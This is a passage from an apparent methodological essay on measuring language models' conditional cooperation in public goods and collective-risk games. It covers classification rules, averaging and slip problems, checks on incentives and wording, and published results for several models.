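| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | free rider | free rider |
| Constant 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | undefined | other | unconditional cooperator |
| Symmetric hump | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 | hump-shaped | hump-shaped |

The hump has a slope of exactly zero because its two halves cancel out. The mean of x is 10 and the mean of y is about 4.5. The rows for 8 and 12 both have an entry of 8, so the first adds about −2 × 3.5 = −7 to the numerator of the slope formula and the second adds about 7. Every other pair of rows cancels in the same way. This player responds to the others in every row, one token for each token, but by slope alone looks as unresponsive as a free rider. The intercept does not reveal the response either, since a player who always gave 4.5 tokens would have the same line. Under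 the cut-offs at half the endowment, the hump counts as free riding because its flat line lies below 10.

The correlation is undefined for the two constant schedules because its formula divides by the spread of the entries, which is zero. Statistical software usually returns a missing value here. If the program then drops schedules with a missing correlation, it removes every free rider from the results. The program should check for all-zero schedules and other constant schedules before it calculates any correlation.

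Clustering would also fail to keep the hump as a separate type here. The hump differs from the free rider's all-zero schedule by 4.5 tokens per row on average, while every other pair of schedules is at least 5.5 tokens apart, so the program would merge the hump with the free rider first.

### Where the rules disagree

The 2001 rule becomes stricter as the table gets shorter. To be significant at 1% in a two-sided test, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 with 21 rows and about 0.76 with eleven. Thöni and Volk's threshold stays at 0.5. A table with a few dips and a correlation of 0.6 therefore counts as conditional cooperation under both rules if it has 21 rows, but only under Thöni and Volk's rule if it has eleven. This means a researcher who shortens the table to run fewer conversations can change a model's type without any change in its behaviour.

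A player who gives nothing until the others give 20, and then gives 10, can be put in three different categories, depending on the rule. Under Thöni and Volk's rule, this player is a conditional cooperator, because the entries never fall as the others give more. Under a rule that relied on the significance test alone, the player would be classed as "other", because the rank correlation is only 0.5, which is not significant. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* defines a free rider as anyone whose average entry is below one token and whose rank correlation is not significant. This player's average is 0.9 tokens, so the player is a free rider under that definition.

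Researchers have loosened the definition of free riding in other ways too. The genetic study sets the limit at 4 tokens of 20 in any row, while Schäffer and colleagues set it at a quarter of the endowment, which raises the share of free riders in their Hungarian survey from 6.8% to 10.6%. Under either limit, someone who gives a fifth of what the others give is a free rider, even though her entries correlate almost perfectly with theirs. Correlation does not measure the size of the response. Schäffer and colleagues illustrate this with several very different schedules, some above and some below exact matching, that all have correlations above 0.89.

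A single token can determine whether a player is classed as hump-shaped or as a conditional cooperator. Suppose a player matches the others up to 14 and then gives 12, 10 and 8 in the last three rows. The table passes the test for conditional cooperation because its correlation is 0.79, and it passes the test for a hump because it rises and then falls. The player is classed as a conditional cooperator because the last entry, 8, is just above the average entry of 7.8. If the last entry were 7, the player would be classed as hump-shaped.

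*Conditional cooperation: Type stability across games* (Eichenseer and Moser, 2019) applied two of the methods to the same 232 US residents, recruited online. Thöni and Volk's rule gave 184 conditional cooperators and 32 free riders. Clustering sorted all 232 into 93 strong conditional cooperators, 90 weak ones, 43 own maximisers and 6 unconditional high contributors. The totals for conditional cooperators are nearly equal, but the strong and weak ones behaved differently when they also played a sequential prisoner's dilemma. About 80% of the strong ones cooperated after cooperation and defected after defection, compared with half of the weak ones.

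For a language model, Thöni and Volk's rule is the best default because a program can apply it without human judgement and the results can be compared with their sample of more than 7,000 people. The label doesn't show how much a player gives, so the results should also include the slope and the average entry. Clustering is riskier because the groups depend on which tables are in the sample. If nearly all of a model's draws are identical, a program set to find four groups will split them by trivial differences. It is safer to cluster the model's tables together with a large set of human ones, or to assign each draw to the nearest of a fixed set of human clusters.

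### One subject answering many times

In a human experiment, a hundred tables usually come from a hundred people, whereas a hundred tables from a model come from one subject answering a hundred times. Averaging the model's tables, as one would average repeated measurements of a person's height, works if they differ only by small errors, but not if they are of different types.

The model from the earlier example, which matches the others exactly in half of its draws and gives nothing in the other half, has an averaged schedule that runs 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, with a slope of 0.5 and a perfect correlation. Thöni and Volk's rule classifies it as a conditional cooperator. A cluster analysis would probably put it among the weak conditional cooperators, who made up 39% of the people in Eichenseer and Moser's experiment. Its averaged schedule looks like that of an ordinary person who gives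 half as much as the others, although no single draw follows that pattern.

This can also happen when the proportions are unequal. If three quarters of the draws match the others' contributions and one quarter are all zeros, the average slope is 0.75, close to the 0.78 that Li and Noussair found among conditional cooperators in groups of four. Averaging can also hide a response to the others' contributions. If half of the draws match the others and half do the reverse, giving 20 when the others give nothing and nothing when they give 20, the average is 10 in every row, which is the schedule of an unconditional cooperator.

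Economists face the same problem when they study groups of people. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2020), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, warn that the average response hides several distinct patterns, most commonly giving nothing and matching others' contributions exactly. The 191 students whom Katuščák and Miklánek tested in Prague had an average slope of 0.495, almost the same as the invented model's. Yet 12% of them were free riders, 9% gave a constant positive amount, and 13% were hump-shaped. An average is easier to mistake for one participant's schedule when all the answers come from a single model than when they come from a group of people.

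The difference affects predictions of what an agent will do. When its partners give 20 each, a true half-matcher will give 10, while an agent based on the mixed model will give either 20 or nothing. If four agents based on the mixed model form a group and each keeps the type it drew, the chance that at least one is a free rider is 15 in 16.

A researcher should therefore classify each draw first and then report the mix, for example "50 of 100 draws were conditional cooperators and 50 were free riders", along with the average slope within each type. This requires each draw to be a whole table. When rows are collected separately, as in Teo's experiments, the researcher can only look at how the answers in each row are distributed. If the answers peak at both zero and full matching, the average may not describe any draw.

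### Slips and random answers

Classifying single draws is sensitive to errors because there is no averaging to smooth them out, and the strict definitions are especially fragile. Suppose a model usually answers zero in every row, but each row has a 2% chance of containing a 1 instead. With 11 rows, the chance of a table without any slip is 0.98^11, or about 80%. With 21 rows, it is about 65%. So roughly 20% to 35% of the draws would lose the free-rider label because of a token or two.

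Under Thöni and Volk's rule, the type assigned to a table with one stray entry depends on the row that entry is in. A table with ten zeros and a single 1 is classified as hump-shaped if the 1 is in any of the nine middle rows, since the entries rise to it and fall after it. The table is classified as conditional cooperation if the 1 is in the last row, and as "other" if it is in the first. A model that almost always gives nothing can therefore have a sizeable minority of its draws classified as hump-shaped. The same happens to a model that usually gives 10 in every row but occasionally gives 11.

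The simplest protection against slips is to apply the rule twice, once exactly and once with a tolerance. The tolerant version counts a table as all zeros if no entry exceeds one token, and as constant if its highest and lowest entries differ by no more than one token. Some researchers have made the first allowance in human experiments, allowing free riders one token of 20. If the two versions give very different mixes of types, the model's types depend on slips, and both mixes belong in the results.

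A model that pays no attention to the rows will also sometimes pass as a conditional cooperator. The chance is easy to calculate for entries in random order. A correlation r across n rows corresponds to a t-value, a standard test statistic, of

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

For a correlation of 0.5 and eleven rows, t is 1.73. The t-distribution with nine degrees of freedom exceeds this value 5.9% of the time. With 21 rows, t is 2.52, and the chance of exceeding it falls to about 1%. The formula is approximate for whole-number entries, but it is close enough for this purpose.

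| Test for conditional cooperation | Random tables that pass, 21 rows | Random tables that pass, 11 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rank correlation, significant at 1% (two-sided) | about 0.5% | about 0.5% |
| Correlation of at least 0.5 | about 1% | about 6% |

About 6 of every 100 random tables with eleven rows pass the 0.5 threshold, although the tie-break classifies a few of them as hump-shaped. If a model produces 8 conditional cooperators in 100 draws and the rest are "other" or hump-shaped, it may be answering at random, since random answers would produce 8 or more about one time in four.

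Random humps are probably more common. Even with the turning point fixed at the third row, at least about 3% of random tables would pass the correlation test for a hump, and the rule accepts seven turning points. The exact rate is hard to derive but easy to estimate by simulation. A program can shuffle the entries of each table across its rows a few thousand times, apply the full rule to every shuffled version, and count how often each label appears. Shuffling preserves how often the model gives each number and removes only the connection between numbers and rows, so it provides a fair baseline for that model.

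### What repeated draws can establish

The significance test in the 2001 rule applies to one table, and it becomes misleading when a researcher pools the rows of many draws. A single table with eleven rows and a Pearson correlation of 0.3 has a p-value of about 0.37, which is no evidence of a trend. At a temperature near zero, a model may return the same table a hundred times. The pooled data then have 1,100 rows and the same correlation, but the p-value is far below one in a billion, even though the other 99 tables are copies that add no new evidence.

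Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more, but it doesn't make each answer a separate subject. A sample of a hundred people, who differ in upbringing, mood and understanding of the game, supports a claim about the population they come from. A hundred draws from a model share the same weights and usually the same prompt, so they support a narrower claim about how often that model gives each kind of answer to that prompt. The usual margins of error for a proportion are valid for this narrower claim.

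The p-value has limited meaning even within one table. Katuščák and Miklánek decline to draw statistical conclusions about individual people's slopes because each person gives only eleven answers, which depend on one another. The same problem arises when a model writes its rows in a single reply, and near temperature zero there is hardly any randomness for a test to assess. The 1% criterion is then best treated as a cut-off for the shape of a table, like the threshold of 0.5.

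A single draw has a type because it is one complete schedule. A prompt, together with a model and its settings, has a mix of types. To speak of a model's type in general, a researcher needs to know that the mix stays much the same when the prompt changes. Suppose a researcher collects 50 draws with each of two wordings. The pooled result is half matchers and half free riders if the first wording yields only matchers and the second only free riders, but also if each wording yields 25 of each. Knowing the wording lets a reader predict the type exactly in the first case but doesn't help in the second. A report should therefore give the mix for each prompt separately before any pooling.

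The number of prompts also limits how precisely a researcher can estimate a model's overall mix. If k is the number of wordings, n the number of draws for each, b the standard deviation of the true share between wordings, and w the average of share × (1 − share) within them, then

standard error = √(b² / k + w / (k × n))

Suppose the share of conditional cooperators averages one half and varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, so that b is 0.2 and w is 0.21. Five wordings with 100 draws each give a standard error of 9 points. Raising the number of draws to 1,000 per wording leaves the standard error at 9 points, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from using only five wordings. Twenty wordings with 25 draws each use the same 500 conversations as the first design but reduce the standard error to 5 points.

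## Checking that the answers reflect the game's incentives

A model's schedule may rise for several reasons. The model may be returning generosity, as the label "conditional cooperator" suggests. It may have misread the payoffs and concluded that matching the others earns it more. It may be treating the table of the others' contributions as a cue to vary its answers with them, or it may be recalling the published experiment and repeating the pattern that most people produced. It may also have a habit of taking an equal share of any common burden, which in a contribution table means giving whatever the others give.

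All five explanations can produce the same table in the standard game. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the payoffs, the other players or the wording and see whether the table changes. Economists developed several of these tests while debating whether the tables people fill in reflect preferences or confusion.

### The dispute over confusion in people

Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people fill in the contribution table for a game with computer players in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016). No other person gained from a participant's contributions, so there was nobody to repay or treat fairly. Anyone who understood this and wanted to earn money should have entered zero in every row. Yet the mix of types was much the same as in games between people, and about half of participants were conditional cooperators. Ferraro and Vossler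 had reported a similar result in 2010. Burton-Chellew and colleagues also found that conditional cooperators were more likely than free riders to misunderstand the game.

They suggested three sources of confusion. Instructions often ask people to "invest" in the project, which makes it sound like a risky venture that pays off only if others invest too. The usual control questions do little to show the conflict between a player's own earnings and the group's. And because the table asks for a separate answer for each average, participants may assume that the average should affect their answers.

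One objection is that participants may not know who, if anyone, collects the computers' earnings, and may give as if somebody did. They may also reciprocate out of habit, even with partners they know are machines. The experiment is good evidence that a rising schedule does not have to reflect a wish to repay anyone. It is weaker evidence that people misread their payoffs, since a person can understand a game and still act from habit.

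### Changing what a token earns

Fallucchi and colleagues tested understanding by changing the payoffs. They had 148 people at the University of East Anglia fill in the 21-row table for four games, without feedback between them. One was the standard game. In the other three, the return from the pot stayed at 0.4, but each additional token that a player kept was worth less than the one before. In the simplest of these, a player who kept x tokens earned, in pounds,

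earnings from kept tokens = 1.18x − 0.03x²

The first token a player keeps is worth £1.15, and each further token is worth 6 pence less. A token put in the pot earns its owner 40 pence. The 13th token kept is worth 43 pence and the 14th only 37, so even a selfish player keeps 13 tokens and gives 7, whatever the others do. Giving fewer than 7 lowers everyone's earnings. If the others give 3 on average and a player matches them, she earns 48 pence less than if she had given 7, and each of the others earns £1.60 less. In the remaining two games, the selfish choice depends on what the others give. As they give more, it falls from 9 tokens to 2 in one game and rises from 4 to 11 in the other.

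Strong conditional cooperators were the 27% of participants whose tables in the standard game came closest to exact matching. A person who matches out of confusion or habit would still give 3 when the others give 3 in the three changed games, but most strong conditional cooperators did not. The most typical of them gave the selfish amount when the others gave less than about 7, and matched the others above that. They matched where it helped the group and stopped where it would have hurt everyone, including themselves. Only four of the 148 participants systematically gave less than the selfish amount in all three changed games, and two of those were strong conditional cooperators.

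These games also help test whether the table itself prompts people to vary their answers. In two of them, a selfish player should also vary her answers, but strong conditional cooperators varied theirs in a recognisably different way. People who struggled with the game seem to have kept their answers roughly constant instead. About 15% of participants gave around 10 tokens whatever the others gave, and did much the same in all four games. They took an average of 201 seconds to answer the control questions, compared with 113 to 118 seconds for selfish players and for strong and weak conditional cooperators.

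This reply answers only part of the challenge. The 2001 rule classified 53% of the participants as conditional cooperators, about twice the share who were strong conditional cooperators. The weak conditional cooperators gave about half as much as the others in the standard game. Their tables varied widely in the changed games, and in two of those games they were not statistically distinguishable from selfish players. Fallucchi and colleagues also did not use computer players, so their study does not explain why people match machines. In people, then, near-exact matching usually goes with an understanding of the payoffs, while a slope of about one half is weaker evidence of any stable rule.

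When testing a language model, the researcher can state the value of each kept token so that the model's weak arithmetic does not determine the result. Stating these values may itself change some answers. Fallucchi and colleagues labelled every token with its value, and their conditional cooperators gave 4.8 tokens unconditionally in the standard game, compared with 8.4 in three earlier experiments, although the mix of types was similar.

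A simpler approach is to keep the standard payoffs and change only the return. The table below shows what happens when a player in a group of four gives one token, and how three kinds of player would fill in their schedules.

| Return | Giver | Other three together | Whole group | Selfish player | Matches only where it helps the group | Matches by habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | gives 0 | gives 0 | matches |
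| 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.6 | −0.2 | gives 0 | gives 0 | matches |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 | gives 0 | matches | matches |
| 1.2 | +0.2 | +3.6 | +3.8 | gives 20 | gives 20 | matches |

The returns of 0 and 1.2 are the clearest tests. At 0, a contributed token disappears, so matching others' contributions makes sense only to a player who would rather destroy a token than stay one ahead. At 1.2, every contributed token benefits everyone, including the giver. The return of 0.2 is harder to interpret because the other three players still gain, so a player might give to repay them even though the group loses overall.

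A model passes if it gives nothing at a return of 0, matches at 0.4 and gives everything at 1.2. Its schedule then depends on the payoffs, so neither a simple misreading nor a bare habit of matching can explain it. Matching at 0.4 could still be a response to what the researcher seems to expect. If a model matches at every return, its schedule in the standard game is not evidence of a preference for reciprocity, because it produces the same schedule at a return of 0, where giving helps nobody.

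Another check keeps the payoffs but makes the numbers in the rows irrelevant. The prompt can say that a program drew the number in each row and that it is unrelated to what anyone gives. If the schedule still rises, the model is following the numbers or guessing at the purpose of the table. If the schedule becomes flat, the model at least distinguishes the others' contributions from arbitrary numbers.

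### Contributions at zero risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested language models in the collective-risk game, which was designed to study collective action against climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account and then sees what everyone gave. Contributions are never refunded. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, all players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a single lottery decides whether everyone loses their remaining units. The researchers set the probability of loss anywhere from 0 to 100%. At 0%, players keep their remaining units even if the group misses the target, so contributing helps nobody.

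An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. If everyone contributes this, each player ends with 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes anything, each player ends with 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk. The two amounts are equal when p is 50%. Below that, the group does best by contributing nothing, and above it by contributing exactly 120 units. At zero risk, any contribution only reduces what the player ends with.

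The researchers tested one model from each of five companies, all of which developers might run in large numbers as agents: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The Qwen and Grok versions were not reasoning models. Six copies of the same model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels. At every risk level above zero, four of the models paid an average of 18 to 22 units per player. Grok 4.20 paid between 29 and 40, with no steady rise as the risk increased. Human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

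A model that contributes the same amount at every risk level above zero may still be responding to the stakes, since a very cautious player might contribute 20 units to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything. Neither caution nor concern for the other players can explain contributing when the risk is zero. Yet only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk, and it went back to about 20 units when the risk was 10%.

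The original prompt did not specify the model's objective, and it stated that the group "must" reach the target. Huynh and colleagues therefore tried a neutral wording without "must", "disaster", "climate account" or the name of the game. They also tried the neutral wording with an added opening that included the phrase "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average number of units each player paid.

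| Model | Zero risk, original wording | Zero risk, neutral wording | Zero risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

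Removing the loaded words made little difference, but with the goal stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost nothing at zero risk. They could evidently work out that paying was pointless there, so their earlier payments probably came from a default assumption about what to aim for, not from misunderstanding the rules. Even with the goal stated, however, they did not weigh the size of the risk, since both still paid about 20 units at 10% risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying its full share at high risk.

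A researcher who uses a contribution table should collect it both with and without a stated goal. Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*, point out that telling a model to maximise its payoff could reveal its ability to calculate and its beliefs about others, but not how it behaves by default. If a model fails at zero return without a goal and passes with one, it can follow the incentives but does not do so unprompted. If it fails both times, as Grok 4.20 did, its contributions are weak evidence of its preferences. Huynh and colleagues tested only one goal, in one phrasing, so they cannot tell whether any explicit goal would have made the models attend to the payoffs or whether the models simply followed an instruction to be selfish.

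### Payoff questions

To check whether models understood the payoffs, Huynh and colleagues questioned them directly during 150 games, in separate calls that could not affect play. All five models correctly answered every one of 3,600 questions about the rules, such as the size of the target. But the prompt contained the answers, so the questions tested reading rather than the ability to use the rules.

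A harder question asked the model whether it would have more money on average if it paid 2 units every round and reached the target, or if it paid nothing and missed it. Paying nothing is better when the risk is below 50%, and paying is better when it is above. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84%. At 10% risk, 97% of these three models' answers from rounds 1 and 5 were that paying nothing was better. Yet the same players paid 20.1 units on average at 10% risk and 20.3 at 90%.

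This gap does not show that the models identified the best move and then made a different one. The question stated both outcomes, whereas a player has to work them out and predict what the others will do. A very cautious player could also give the right answer about averages and still choose to pay. Huynh and colleagues did not ask the question at zero risk, where caution could not explain paying.

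Qwen3-235B erred in the opposite direction. It answered all 90 times that paying nothing was better, even at 90% risk, but still paid about 18 units. Misreading the payoffs cannot explain why it paid, because its error favored keeping the money.

For the standard public goods game, three questions cover the main points. If you put in one more token, how do your own earnings change? How do the group's total earnings change? If the others put in 10 on average, which contribution earns you the most? The correct answers are −0.6, +0.6 and 0. The researcher should ask these questions in a separate conversation so that the model does not treat the contribution table as an arithmetic exercise. The researcher should also test the wording. When Huynh and colleagues asked how much cash a player would have after contributing nothing, some models started from the money they had left halfway through the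 game instead of the amount they had at the start.

Correct answers show that the model can work out the payoffs when asked, but not that it uses them when it chooses. If the answers are wrong, the schedule may not reflect a preference. The errors explain the schedule only if they would make giving look more attractive than it is.

### Computer players and scripted partners

The researcher can repeat the test with computer players by describing the other three members as simple programs that choose their amounts at random, and adding that nobody receives their earnings. Everything else, including the rows of the table, stays the same as in the version with people. If the slope is the same in both versions, the schedule does not measure concern for the other players. The model may have misread the payoffs or may match any partner, and this test cannot separate the two explanations. If the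 slope falls to zero, the model takes into account whether anyone benefits. It may also have recognised a familiar test of selfishness, so this result is more convincing when the same model passes the tests with changed returns.

Huynh and colleagues also used scripted partners but did not reveal this to the models, so they tested how models respond to a partner's behaviour rather than its identity. One model played with five partners who all followed the same rule. The table shows the model's average total contribution over ten rounds, across risk levels from 10% to 90%.

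| Model | Partners always pay 0 | Partners always pay 2 | Partners always pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

The first three models look like hump-shaped contributors here, which the rules of this game could explain. If all five partners pay nothing, the target is impossible to reach, and if all five pay 4, they reach it without help, so paying nothing is the best response in both cases. The same shape in the standard public goods game would need another explanation, because there the cost of giving does not depend on what the others do.

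The models paid something in all 500 games with these two kinds of partner. Some early payments are understandable, since a player needs a few rounds to learn how its partners behave, but payments after the outcome is settled are harder to justify. GPT-5.6 Luna made no late payments of this kind, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite made very few. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 paid another 8 to 16 units per game after that point. The prompt did not show the running total, so addition errors may explain some of these payments.

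For every model except Grok 4.20, the partners' rule explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, and the level of risk, alone or in combination with the partners' rule, explained at most 5%. Risk would explain half of the variation for a player who always chose the best response. These four models therefore responded to their partners but hardly at all to the level of risk. Grok 4.20 responded little to either. It opened with 4 units in about half of its games and with 2 in the rest, and this first move explained 74% of the variation in its contributions.

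A model can therefore pass a test of whether it responds to its partners but fail a test of whether it responds to payoffs. Passing the first test supports calling the model "conditional", but whether it is a "cooperator" depends on the second, because a player who ignores what a contribution achieves is not giving for the group's benefit.

In groups that mixed two models, one player's fixed habit could make the whole group miss the target. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups made up only of Qwen3-235B reached the target in 2 of 110 games, but would have reached it in all 110 if every player had repeated its previous contribution in the last round. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed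 slightly more than an equal share, and groups of five Haiku players and one Qwen3-235B player succeeded in all 30 games.

Generous partners had the opposite effect. One Grok 4.20 player was enough for five Qwen3-235B players to reach the target in 25 of 30 games. When five of the six players were Grok 4.20, three of the other models contributed less than an equal share: Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 16.1 units, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 14.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna 10.5.

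Within any one group, whoever pays less earns more. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy others who earn more than they do. In a population of six, a single group, this copying favoured Qwen3-235B. At 90% risk, the resulting mix of models reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. With 30 agents in randomly mixed groups, copying instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at risks of 50% and 90%. A model's success in a group of its own copies is thus a poor guide to how well its behaviour will do in groups with other models.

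### Wording and labels

Even if a model responds to payoffs, its contributions may also depend on the story used to present the game. Engel and colleagues tested this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. Pairs of copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma ten times, with one copy moving first in each round. Each player earned 20 cents if both cooperated and 8 cents if both defected. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 28 cents, and the cooperator earned nothing. The baseline prompt described the two players as being "together" in an experiment. Another version gave them a common enemy, and a third made them competitors in a market. The payoffs were the same in all three versions, and 200 pairs of each model played each version.

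| Description | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Common enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The table shows how often players cooperated. The human figures come from an earlier experiment by Engel and Rand in which people played only once, so the levels are not strictly comparable. Competition lowered cooperation among both people and models, and GPT-4 responded to the descriptions more strongly than the older GPT-3.5.

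These results do not show that the models ignored the incentives, because a change in wording can alter what a choice means even if every payoff stays the same. The competition prompt said that two cooperating sellers "exploit customers", which gives a player who cares about outsiders a reason to defect. The baseline was not fully neutral either, since it pointed out that both players would be better off if both cooperated.

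The effect also depended on the partner. When GPT-4 moved first in games with people, it cooperated most in the common-enemy version, about 16 percentage points more than in the baseline. The people in that version also defected less often in the first round, so some of GPT-4's extra cooperation may have been a response to that.

Huynh and colleagues found that small changes to the prompt could strongly affect some models' contributions. Their original prompt twice hinted at an equal split, for example by noting that the target meant an average of 2 units per player per round. Removing these hints raised Qwen3-235B's contribution from 18.4 to 34.7 units, averaged over risks of 10% and 90%. One rewording that kept every rule and both hints cut Grok 4.20's average from 35.1 to 20.6. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna barely changed their average contributions in either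 case, so an equal split seems to be a robust default for these three.

The best way to test the effect of wording on a contribution table is to vary the return as well. The researcher can write a plain description of the game and one with a story, and use each with returns of 0, 0.4 and 1.2. If the story changes how much the model gives at 0.4, but the model still gives nothing at 0 and everything at 1.2, the wording affects its willingness to cooperate rather than its understanding of the payoffs. If the model responds to the return under only one description, the researcher can claim that it understands the incentives only under that description. Stable answers under both descriptions rule out an effect of those particular words, but they could also come from a habit of giving the same answers regardless of the return.

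### Recall of published experiments

Removing the game's name is a weak precaution against recall, because a model can recognize an experiment just as well from its numbers.

Huynh and colleagues tested a neutral wording that removed both the name "collective-risk social dilemma" and the climate story. The four models that had contributed at zero risk still did so, so they did not need the name to produce their usual answers. But the prompt kept the original experiment's six players, 40 units, ten rounds and target of 120, so a model could have recognised the game anyway. The results are better evidence that most of the models were not copying published human behaviour. Human groups did much better at high risk than at low risk, while these models showed no such difference. They could still have been repeating the equal split that often appears in discussions of such games.

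A stronger test is to disguise the game in steps. One version uses the standard name, wording and numbers. Another removes the name, and a third also changes the numbers and the story. For example, five farms might share the work of running a pump, each with 12 hours to give or keep. Because the new numbers slightly change the incentives, the researcher should also test them with the original wording. If the schedule changes only when the story does, the model may have been recalling the experiment, or it may apply different norms to farmers. If the schedule stays the same in every version, recall of a single study is an unlikely explanation, but the model may still have learned a general pattern from many studies.

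Asking the model in a separate conversation whether it recognises the game and what people usually do in it also helps. Recognition alone does not invalidate a schedule, since an economist who knows the literature can still have her own preferences, and a model that fails to name the study may still be influenced by it. The most informative prompt looks like the famous experiment but has a return of 1.2. A model that relies on memory will match the others' contributions, as people do in the original, while one that works from the stated payoffs has every reason to give all 20 tokens in every row.

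## What elicitation has found in language models

Only Teo appears to have asked language models for something close to the Zurich contribution table. Teo asked three models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, released in 2024, how much they would give at each of eleven levels of giving by the other players. Other researchers have either collected conditional replies in two-player games, where a player can only cooperate or defect, or let models play without asking for a contribution table. There seems to be no published contribution table for a model released in 2026.

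### Slopes in Qwen 2.5

The labels 1.5B, 7B and 32B in the names of Teo's three models give their parameters in billions. Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training. The game had the usual four players, 20 tokens and return of 0.4. In each prompt, Teo gave one amount that the other three players each put in, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and asked for the model's own contribution. Teo collected twenty answers for each amount at each of five temperatures and fitted a straight line. The table shows the slopes, with standard errors in brackets.

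| Temperature | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.21 (0.07) | 0.31 (0.17) | 0.55 (0.15) |
| 0.5 | 0.23 (0.07) | 0.34 (0.18) | 0.70 (0.07) |
| 0.7 | 0.18 (0.07) | 0.27 (0.17) | 0.57 (0.09) |
| 1.0 | 0.12 (0.04) | 0.25 (0.16) | 0.49 (0.08) |
| 1.3 | 0.14 (0.05) | 0.25 (0.17) | 0.47 (0.08) |

At temperature 0.5, the 32B model gave about 7 tokens more when the others gave 15 each than when they gave 5. The 1.5B model gave about 2 more.

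The slope rises with model size at all five temperatures, but only some of the differences are large relative to their standard errors. The smallest and largest models differ by more than two standard errors at every temperature, while the 7B and 32B models never do. None of the 7B model's slopes is two standard errors above zero. Teo describes the smaller models as playing a fixed level whatever the others do. This is too strong for the 1.5B model, which responds weakly but measurably.

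Teo places the slopes of human conditional cooperators between 0.5 and 0.7 and concludes that the 32B model falls in the human range, although the model's slope drops just below 0.5 at the two highest temperatures. Conditional cooperators in Arizona averaged 0.78 in groups of four, well above most of the model's values, while all the students in Prague together averaged 0.495. The Prague average is the fairer comparison because the model's slope also averages over all its answers, not only those that look cooperative.

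### The shape behind a slope

Teo's standard errors give some indication of whether a schedule rises steadily, jumps or bends back, which the slope alone does not show. Each line is based on 220 answers between 0 and 20. If Teo had fitted the lines to the individual answers, the standard errors would be at most about 0.11, however scattered the answers were. Six of the fifteen published errors are larger, so Teo presumably fitted each line to eleven averages of twenty answers each. In that case, the 7B model's standard error of 0.17 means that its averages typically lie 3.6 tokens from the line. Chance alone can't explain that distance, because an average of twenty answers has a standard error of at most 2.3 tokens. The 7B model's average schedule therefore probably contains a jump or a bend.

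Teo reports only slopes, so the shape of the 7B model's schedule is unknown. Two invented schedules fit the model's figures equally well, each with a slope of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.17. In the first, the player gives nothing when the others give nothing and 13 tokens in every other row. In the second, the player matches the others up to 12 tokens and then gives 12, 9, 6 and 4 in the last four rows. Thöni and Volk's rule classifies the first player as a conditional cooperator and the second as a hump-shaped contributor.

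These results also don't show the share of each type, because Teo collected the rows separately. A minority of hump-shaped draws would be especially hard to notice. If nine draws in ten matched the others exactly and the tenth followed the symmetric hump from the earlier example, the average would still rise in every row, with a slope of 0.9.

The prompt also differed from the Zurich instructions by describing ten rounds with the same four participants instead of a single round. It then asked the model to suppose what the others would place "this round". In a ten-round game, a selfish player may give now to keep the others giving later. The slopes could therefore reflect reciprocity, an investment in future rounds or a habit of matching, and Teo did not vary the return on contributions to separate these explanations.

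### Contributions over ten rounds

Teo also had Qwen 2.5 models play the ten rounds under 360 combinations of settings: six sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, base or instruction-tuned models, and neutral, cooperative or competitive wording. Each combination had 24 groups of four, to match the 96 people in an experiment in St. Gallen.

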